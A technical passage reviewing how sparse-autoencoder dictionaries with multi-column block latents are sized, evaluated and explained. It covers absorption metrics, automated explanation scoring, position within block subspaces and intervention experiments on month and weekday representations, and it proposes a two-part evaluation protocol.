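The obvious solution is to give latents different widths. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on synthetic data, with 128 blocks of one column, 38 of two and 90 of three. They tested four ways of selecting the active blocks:

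- Selecting by norm favoured the three-column blocks, which have larger norms on average. Most of the line segments ended up in them, and the curved features collapsed.
- Dividing each norm by √b had the opposite effect and favoured the one-column blocks too much.
- Subtracting a penalty proportional to b from each norm failed in a similar way.
- A JumpReLU encoder with an L0 penalty failed too.

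The mixed dictionary would have had a lower loss than one with blocks of equal width if each feature had gone to a block of the right size, but training didn't reach that arrangement. Jerpelea and Ananthram explain that features settle into blocks in the first few epochs, and that moving a feature later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Lower the rank with a penalty

SASA gives every group the same number of columns and relies on a nuclear-norm penalty to switch off the ones the group doesn't need. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the group's singular values. Among maps with the same sum of squared singular values, it is lowest for those with a few large values and the rest near zero. For example, singular values of 3 and 4 add up to 7, while 5 and 0 add up to 5, although the squares sum to 25 in both cases.

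Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations made from 128 features, each with one to eight dimensions. Eight features were active at a time. The dictionary had 128 groups of ten columns and also activated eight groups at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi matched groups to features and counted how many singular values were needed to reach 90% of the total sum of squares.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
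|---|---|---|
| Rank for one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Rank for eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Explained variance | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, the rank is 7.1 for a line and 8.1 for an eight-dimensional subspace, so it is almost useless for estimating a feature's dimension. The penalty separates the two cases by lowering the line's rank to 4.2, and it barely affects the larger features. But the rank still overestimates the line's dimension by about three.

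The average also includes only active groups that capture at least half of their matched feature's subspace. The measure uses weights, so it counts directions the group could transmit even if its inputs rarely vary along them. The covariance of the group's contributions would be a better guide to the feature's dimension.

### SASA with narrower and wider groups

Dalili and Mahdavi also varied the group width on GPT-2, using 12,288 columns in groups of 2, 4, 6 or 8. They held the number of active coordinates fixed, so narrower groups meant more active groups. The results below are for widths of two and six with 30 active coordinates. Lower absorption is better.

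| | 15 groups of two | 5 groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| First-letter absorption | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| Concept-family absorption | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| Accuracy in naming the family member | 62.7% | 69.7% |

One would expect this trade-off if a word's first letter is a set of simple features and a family such as weekdays is a single feature with several dimensions. However, the first-letter result doesn't hold in other settings. With 60 active coordinates, groups of four had the lowest first-letter absorption, and with 240, groups of six did. In the main dictionary of 24,576 columns, with 120 active coordinates, groups of two did worse than groups of six on both kinds of absorption. The first-letter test also scores single coordinates, which depend on the arbitrary axes inside each group.

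The result for concept-family scores is more consistent, but width may not be its main cause. The next table rearranges those scores by the number of active groups.

| Active groups | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 6 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | | 7.9% | |
| 10 | | | 5.5% | |
| 15 | 19.3% | 28.1% | | 5.1% |
| 20 | | | 25.5% | |
| 30 | 29.2% | 36.0% | | 50.5% |
| 40 | | | 36.6% | |
| 60 | 51.4% | 57.4% | | |
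| 120 | 78.9% | | | |

Absorption mostly rises with the number of active groups within each column, but wider groups don't consistently do better within a row. The widest groups do best at 15 active groups and worst at 30. Much of the apparent advantage of wide groups could therefore come from having fewer groups active on each token. Having fewer active groups can be a good reason to use wide ones, but it isn't evidence that families need six dimensions.

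### A procedure for choosing the width

1. Set the permitted error from the tasks that matter, and decide which budget to hold equal.
2. Train dictionaries at several widths, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, each at several levels of sparsity and with more than one random seed. Use an SAE with a free encoder as the flat baseline.
3. For each width, find the shortest description at the permitted error over all sparsity levels. Treat widths as tied if they differ by less than the seeds do.
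4. Train one dictionary with blocks about twice as wide as the best candidate. For each latent, count the directions with a variance above δ, and plot the distribution of these counts.
5. Choose a width that covers most latents. If a few need many more dimensions, either accept a wider block for all of them or report that the dictionary will split those features.
6. Rotate each latent to its principal axes and remove the directions below δ. Then measure the reconstruction error again, since many small losses can add up.

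Trimming after training in this way gives latents different numbers of dimensions without making blocks of different sizes compete during training. Nobody seems to have compared this method with the nuclear-norm penalty.

Three problems can remain at any width. Idle dimensions are the easiest to find. Their variance is below δ, or removing them barely changes the error. If most latents have idle dimensions, the blocks are too wide.

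Unrelated features can also share a block. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single three-column block. Rank measures can't distinguish such a block from one that holds a single three-dimensional feature. If the three features are perpendicular, equally strong and never active together, both blocks have a stable rank of 3 and a utilization of 1.

Plotting the contributions along their principal axes can reveal whether a block merges one-dimensional features, because these form separate lines. For example, one MolmoAct2 block for the robot's gripper forms an X-shaped cloud, and each side of the gripper corresponds to a single SAE latent. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* presents this as one feature that unites two views of the gripper, but the shape would also fit two one-dimensional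 features in one block. The reducibility test of Engels and colleagues checks whether the parts are independent or never active together, so it could help decide between these interpretations.

A feature split over several blocks is the hardest problem to detect. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic tests, a split feature almost always occupied two blocks, even though three columns were enough for every shape. The two blocks were nearly perpendicular, so a check for overlapping subspaces would miss them. For the same reason, low overlap doesn't rule out splitting in a GPT-2 SASA dictionary, where only 0.16% of pairs among the 500 most active groups had an overlap above 0.5.

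Comparing training runs is more informative. Over ten seeds, every synthetic feature fitted in a single block at least once, so if a feature takes one block in some runs and two in others, training probably split it, rather than a lack of columns. Ablation can also help identify split concepts. If removing one block has little effect on a concept but removing several has a large effect, the concept is probably spread over them.

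Allowing more active blocks made splitting worse. With four features present and eight blocks active, no feature fitted in a single block. Jerpelea and Ananthram had more success with a selection rule they call Tournament Top-K, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% without changing the block width. The rule goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already accepted. If two blocks come to overlap strongly, the rule permanently gives priority to the one it has accepted more often in such conflicts.

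## Score explanations of latents with several coordinates

A dictionary usually has too many latents for people to work out by hand what each one responds to. In automated interpretation, a language model writes an explanation of each latent, and a test measures how well the explanation predicts the latent's activity. The usual test was designed for latents with one coordinate, so for a block latent, which has several, it checks only whether the explanation predicts when the latent is active, not its position within the block.

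### How SAEBench scores an explanation

Dalili and Mahdavi scored their dictionaries with the procedure that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built into *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs.

1. Sample 1,000 latents that are active at least occasionally, and record their values on two million tokens of text.
2. For each latent, collect the sequences with the highest values, and draw some others with probability proportional to their value. Mark the tokens on which the latent is active.
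3. Have a language model write a short explanation from these examples.
4. Build a test set of 14 unmarked sequences. Two have the highest values, two come from the draw weighted by value, and ten are random.
5. Give the explanation and the shuffled test set to a judge, gpt-4o-mini, which picks the sequences that it expects to activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

A judge that always answered "none of them" would get ten of 14 right, or 71%, if the latent was inactive on all the random sequences. In practice, the latent will be active on some of them. A latent active on 0.49% of tokens, the average in the GPT-2 comparison, is active about 0.6 times per 128 tokens. The baseline therefore varies between latents, and anyone reporting these scores should measure it. Karvonen and colleagues also note that such scores have often failed to distinguish between SAE designs.

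Steps 2, 4 and 5 all need a single value per latent to rank sequences and decide which count as active. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies a similar procedure to diffusion language models, explicitly uses a threshold on the value to label each stretch of text as active or inactive.

For a block latent, the natural value is the norm of its decoded contribution, ‖D_g z_g‖. This always equals the norm of the coordinates, ‖z_g‖, only if the block's columns are orthonormal. SASA's columns have length 1 but need not be perpendicular. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the coordinates (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have norm 1.41, but their contributions have norms 1.90 and 0.63. Dalili and Mahdavi use the norm of the contribution for scoring, although SASA selects its groups by the norm of the coordinates.

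### Why SASA's groups score lower

On GPT-2, SASA's explanations score 83.2%, while those of the flat dictionaries score 86.3% (TopK), 87.7% (BatchTopK) and 88.4% (Matryoshka). The standard deviations are at most 0.5 points, but they come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if someone retrained the dictionaries. If 71% is roughly the right baseline, the gap is larger than it looks, because SASA gets 41% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score and the flat dictionaries get 52% to 59%.

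Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group combining several related values is harder to capture in one description. The average SASA group is active on 20/4,096 of tokens, the same rate as the average flat latent (120/24,576), so if breadth is the problem, it must be because a group's contexts are more varied. One could check this by adding up the contributions of six related flat latents and scoring the sum as a single unit. If its score also drops to about 83%, breadth would be enough to explain the gap.

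The explanation may also describe only part of what the group does. The five strongest published contexts for Group 1473, the GPT-2 group for days, months, years and seasons, all mention a weekday. A language model that saw only those would probably write "days of the week", and the judge would then reject a sequence about March. Drawing extra examples in proportion to their activation value helps only somewhat, because it also favours strong activations. Something similar may have happened with Group 1711. Its automatic label is about sports titles and awards, but the group also has a separate cluster for the sports themselves.

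This explanation is the easiest to test. The test would use the same dictionary and judge, but draw examples evenly from all parts of the block's subspace. If the score rises, the original examples were too narrow.

The groups could also contain unrelated features, which no short description would fit. *SAGE* (2025) criticises single-pass explanations of flat latents for this reason and instead tests several hypotheses about each latent. For a block, one could write a separate explanation for each region of its subspace. If these explanations score well but no single description of the whole block does, the block probably mixes features. The published averages could result from any of these causes.

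### Scores per latent and the number of latents

A lower score per latent may be acceptable if there are far fewer latents to explain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that explaining and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, including $45 for scoring. At that rate, SASA's 4,096 groups would cost about $380 and the 24,576 flat latents about $2,280. With $2,280, one could spend six times as much on each group as on each flat latent.

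Multiplying the 17% error rate by the number of latents would not give the number of mistakes on ordinary text, because the test sets contain far more active sequences than ordinary text does.

The length of the explanations also matters, because joining six short explanations into a long one reduces their number without making the dictionary easier to understand. It would be fairer to plot the score against the total number of words, both for the whole dictionary and for the latents active on one token. The second total relies on independent additivity, because it assumes that a reader can combine the explanations of 20 groups or 120 flat latents.

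### Read position from principal components

Because the axes inside a block are arbitrary, an explanation of "coordinate 2" would describe an accident of training. The principal components that Fel and colleagues use to display positions avoid this. If the columns of V_g are the principal directions of the block's contributions, the position is

$$u_g = V_g^{\top} D_g z_g$$

This gives the same axes whatever rotation the training happened to produce, except for their signs.

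However, it doesn't work for a perfect circle. Twelve evenly spaced months have the same variance along every axis in their plane, so small irregularities in the sample determine where the axes point. One can fix the axes by convention, for example by putting January at 0 degrees and February on the positive side. Even stable axes follow variance and may not match anything a person would name. Dalili and Mahdavi leave the search for meaningful coordinates inside a group to future work.

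For images, Fel and colleagues show the first three coordinates as red, green and blue. A map of the norm shows where in the image a block is active, and the colours show how its contribution varies there. In one DINOv3 block for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes get different colours. The researchers also choose points along a path through a block's contributions and synthesise an image for each by optimising its pixels. Along one path, the images change smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets.

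These pictures can suggest hypotheses but are weak evidence. Three colours can't show a fourth coordinate, and the galleries contain selected blocks. A smooth series of images might also come from a path through a random subspace, since small changes in the target usually produce small changes in the optimised image. Synthesising images along random paths of the same length would show how much smoothness to expect by chance.

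A projection fitted to the expected answer is even riskier. For Group 1473, Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the group's six coordinates for each of the 12 months, then fitted a linear map from these averages to evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. Six random coordinates and an offset would explain about 55% of the variance on average (6/11), so the result needs to be compared with fits to shuffled months. The month ring in Mistral-7B is more convincing if its projection was chosen without using the calendar, because calendar order is only one of about 20 million distinct orders of 12 points around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections.

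Sometimes the true position is known, as when Fel and colleagues rendered 12 three-dimensional models under a moving sun and looked for DINOv3 blocks that varied with the lighting. The norm of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and another block tracked cast shadows. But they ranked the blocks using the whole series, so they had no unseen objects left for testing. The clearest result is also about the norm, which may not show a benefit from several dimensions because a flat latent's value might track brightness just as well. They expected an SAE to split lighting into many directions but didn't report the same measurements for an SAE.

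### Do the coordinates identify the family member?

Dalili and Mahdavi ran a test that does use position. They took ten families of words, such as weekdays, months, colours and countries, each with 4 to 16 members. For each family, they chose the one SASA group, or up to six flat latents, that best detected any member. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the member from the chosen coordinates. The choice of axes doesn't matter in this test, because a linear classifier can undo a rotation.

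| Decoder columns allowed | SASA | BatchTopK, the best flat dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Up to 24 | 94.8% | 86.7% |

A group that detects weekdays usually also encodes which weekday it is. This information is useful to someone who finds the group by searching for weekdays, but the presence score doesn't measure it.

Even with equal limits, the comparison with flat dictionaries is not entirely fair, because a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. A flat dictionary would tell the days of the week apart using latents that each respond to a single day. A latent that responds only to Tuesday is active on about a seventh of the examples (if the days are equally common), so it was excluded.

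The dictionaries with 12,288 columns and 30 active coordinates show a sign of this. Each of the three flat designs had exactly the same accuracy with a limit of 24 columns as with a limit of six (51.6% for TopK, for example). Probably no more than six latents qualified for any family, and some families may have had fewer, so the flat dictionaries probably didn't use all the columns they were allowed.

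A fairer test would choose the flat latents that best identify the member on the training examples. With six latents that each respond to one month, a classifier could identify six months and would have to guess among the other six, for an accuracy of 58%. The block might well keep its advantage over six columns. With 24 columns, every family could have one latent per member, and the advantage could disappear.

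### Absorption depends on the unit

Feature absorption makes explanations misleading. If a latent is explained as firing on words that start with S, anyone who relies on that explanation will be wrong about the words on which other latents fire in its place. Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption in three steps.

1. Train a linear probe to recognise each first letter from the network's activations. The probe's direction stands for the letter.
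2. Find the main latents for the letter. Start with the best one, and add another only if it raises F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.
3. On words that the probe gets right, measure how much of the activation's component along the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from others.

Mean absorption is the average share that comes from other latents. Full absorption is how often all the main latents are inactive while another latent supplies a large part of the component (at least 40% in the version Dalili and Mahdavi use). In their main GPT-2 comparison, SASA scored lowest on every measure.

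| | SASA | Lowest flat result |
|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| First letters, full | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Concept families, mean | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Concept families, full | 10.9% | 25.0% |

The family result was more consistent than the first-letter result. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the tests with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. SASA had the lowest mean absorption for families in all nine settings, though by only half a point in one of them. For first letters, it had the lowest in only four.

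The first-letter result also depends on the axes, because that test scores single coordinates. If one coordinate detects the letter S and we rotate the group by 45 degrees, two coordinates each carry part of the signal. The test counts the second as a main latent only if it raises F1 enough. If it doesn't, absorption appears to rise, although the dictionary produces the same reconstructions. Repeating the test with several random rotations would show how much the score depends on the axes.

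For families, the whole group is the unit, which removes this problem but gives SASA six columns per main unit, compared with one for a flat dictionary. If a single flat latent already detects months well, a second one may not improve F1 by 0.03, so it stays outside the main set and its contribution counts as absorption. Part of SASA's advantage could come from this rule. Rerunning the family test with six flat latents per main unit would check this.

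### Class detection and smooth maps on DINOv3

The same imbalance affects the search for the single DINOv3 latent that best detects each ImageNet class. Fel and colleagues use a flat latent's value directly, but for a block they fit the direction by logistic regression, project the contribution of each of the image's 196 patches onto it, and use the highest value. Blocks had a higher F1 than flat latents at every number of active latents.

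A flat dictionary should get the same freedom, with b latents and fitted weights for each class. It would also help to count how many classes map to the same block. If one block detects twenty breeds of dog along twenty directions, it represents dogs well, but its presence explanation would be "dog" and its position explanation would cover the breeds.

Fel and colleagues also measured how smoothly each latent's activity varies across an image. For the eight strongest latents in each image, they added up the differences in activity between neighbouring patches. With 64 active latents, activity was about five times smoother for blocks of four columns than for flat latents. They interpret this as a sign that blocks follow continuous properties of a scene.

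Some of this difference in smoothness comes from using the norm. Suppose a feature has the same strength on four neighbouring patches but changes position halfway. The block's norm is 1, 1, 1, 1, which has no variation. Two flat latents that tile the feature have values of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, with one jump each, so their maps are rougher even if the dictionaries contain the same information. Pooling related flat latents before measuring smoothness would again make the comparison fairer. Smoothness also doesn't show that a latent is informative, since a latent that was equally active on every patch of every image would be perfectly smooth.

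### Interventions on months and weekdays

All the tests so far are correlational. To check whether Mistral-7B uses the information in a group, Dalili and Mahdavi gave it prompts that contain a sentence naming a month or weekday, then repeat the sentence up to that name. They changed the layer 8 activation at the first mention and measured the total probability of month names, or weekday names, as the next word.

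| | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Group's subspace removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Name replaced by an unrelated noun | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Noun plus the group's vector | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Noun plus twice the group's vector | 78.7% | 80.1% |

Removing a random subspace of the same size or subtracting a random vector with the same length as the removed part had no measurable effect. Removing the second-best group for months or weekdays lowered the probability by at most two percentage points. The selected groups clearly matter, but the probability stays above 40% without them, so the model must also represent the information elsewhere.

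These interventions test only whether the concept of a month is present. They measure the total probability of month names, which would not change if "March" became "June". The added vector also contains almost no information about position on the ring, because it averages the group's contributions over the names. Averaging points around a ring gives its centre, which represents "month" in general. A flat latent could have such a direction too, but the experiment included no flat dictionary for comparison.

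To test position, one would move the group's contribution from March's place on the ring to June's, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the probability of "June". Engels and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the weekday circle in Mistral-7B, but found the circle by grouping flat latents. The same experiment inside a SASA group would show whether the model uses the position the group represents.

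### Automatic labels for regions and axes

Recent methods automate parts of a position explanation. In *From Directions to Regions*, GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of MFA's regions from 25 contexts each. For each of a region's ten directions of variation, it also labelled the 12 contexts with the highest coordinates and, separately, the 12 with the lowest. The labels were coarse, recording whether a region was broad or narrow and whether a direction separated contexts by meaning or by syntax. Graduate students in language processing also labelled examples to check the model's labels.

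The students and the model rarely chose "no pattern". This is encouraging, but these directions are as arbitrary as the axes of a block. Perhaps almost any direction inside a region is meaningful, or people and models can find a pattern in almost any 12 contexts. Labelling contexts with shuffled coordinates would distinguish these explanations.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, extend the method to models that process images and text. They label 1,000 regions, using the 25 image patches or pieces of text that most clearly belong to each. Each region gets one description, so this is a presence explanation. They report an agreement of 0.727 between human ratings and an automatic judge, but those ratings are about steering the model's output and don't validate the labels. They also build two codes for retrieving matching images and text, one with only the region and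 one that adds the coordinates inside it. Comparing the two codes on the same task is a simple way to measure what position adds.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a prediction test for explanations of a single axis. It studies pairs of chatbot responses, and the sign of each latent indicates which response has more of some property. One language model writes an explanation from the five pairs with the largest values. For each of up to 100 held-out pairs, another model chooses the response that fits the explanation better, or neither. The explanation passes if the choices match the signs significantly more often than chance, after a correction for testing many latents. The same test would work for one principal axis of a block, if each pair contained one context from each end of the axis.

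### A proposed two-part protocol

The protocol below combines these ideas. It is a proposal, with no published results behind it yet.

1. Compute the norm of the block's decoded contribution on a large sample of text or images. Set aside part of the sample for testing.
2. Choose examples from all parts of the block's subspace as well as from different levels of strength. Have a language model write the presence explanation.
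3. Score it on held-out inputs, half of them active. A judge that always gives the same answer then scores 50%. Report the errors for each part of the subspace, since a narrow explanation will fail in some parts and not in others.
4. Compute the position u on the active inputs. Give the language model examples with their positions, and have it write a rule that connects position to meaning.
5. Have the judge predict the positions of held-out active inputs from the rule. Compare its predictions û with the true positions:

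$$R^2_{\text{pos}} = 1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert u_i-\hat u_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert u_i-\bar u\rVert^2}$$

Here ū is the average position. Predicting the average every time gives a score of about 0. Since the block is active on all the inputs, knowing only what it detects doesn't improve the score. If the judge is bad at producing numbers, it can instead choose which of two inputs belongs at a given position, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

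Two controls are essential. In the first, the evaluator shuffles the positions among the examples, has the language model write a new rule, and scores that rule against the true positions. In the second, the evaluator uses only the training examples to choose as many flat latents as the block has columns, then puts their combined contribution through the same steps. Explanations of both kinds of unit should have the same length limit, and the report should state how many words each one uses.

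Blocks that use only one dimension don't need steps 4 and 5, except for the sign. For a block like Group 1473, the rule might be a list of regions for days, months, years and seasons. This is a legitimate explanation, but it will have a higher word count than a rule for a single curve.

### The protocol on the month circle

Suppose a block with six columns represents the months as 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The presence explanation could be "names of months used as dates". It includes "used as dates" because "march" and "may" are also verbs. Dalili and Mahdavi kept those two names only in date contexts for the same reason. The position rule could be "January is at 0 degrees, and each later month is 30 degrees further".

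For a held-out sentence about a lease that ends in April, the judge would predict 90 degrees. If the true angle is 105, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos 15° = 0.07. The variance of the points is 1, so if errors are typically this large, the score is 93%. A judge that was always one month off would still score 73%, which overstates its accuracy, so the share of inputs whose nearest month is correct is also worth reporting. Predictions unrelated to the true angles would score about −100%.

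Six flat latents could explain nearly as much variance as the block. If they point at every second month, and the months in between activate a neighbouring latent, they reproduce half the points exactly and leave an error of 0.25 on the others. They then explain 87.5% of the variance, compared with the block's 93%. But the judge would often be unable to tell which of two months a latent represents, so the share of correct months would be much lower.

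The most informative version hides some months from the language model that writes the rule. If April, June, September and December are hidden, a list of the other eight months' positions doesn't cover a sentence about June, but the calendar rule predicts 150 degrees. Randomly assigning the hidden months to the four empty positions would get all four right one time in 24, so the test should be repeated with other months hidden. When June is hidden, a flat latent that responds only to June has no active examples, so the language model can't write an explanation for it.
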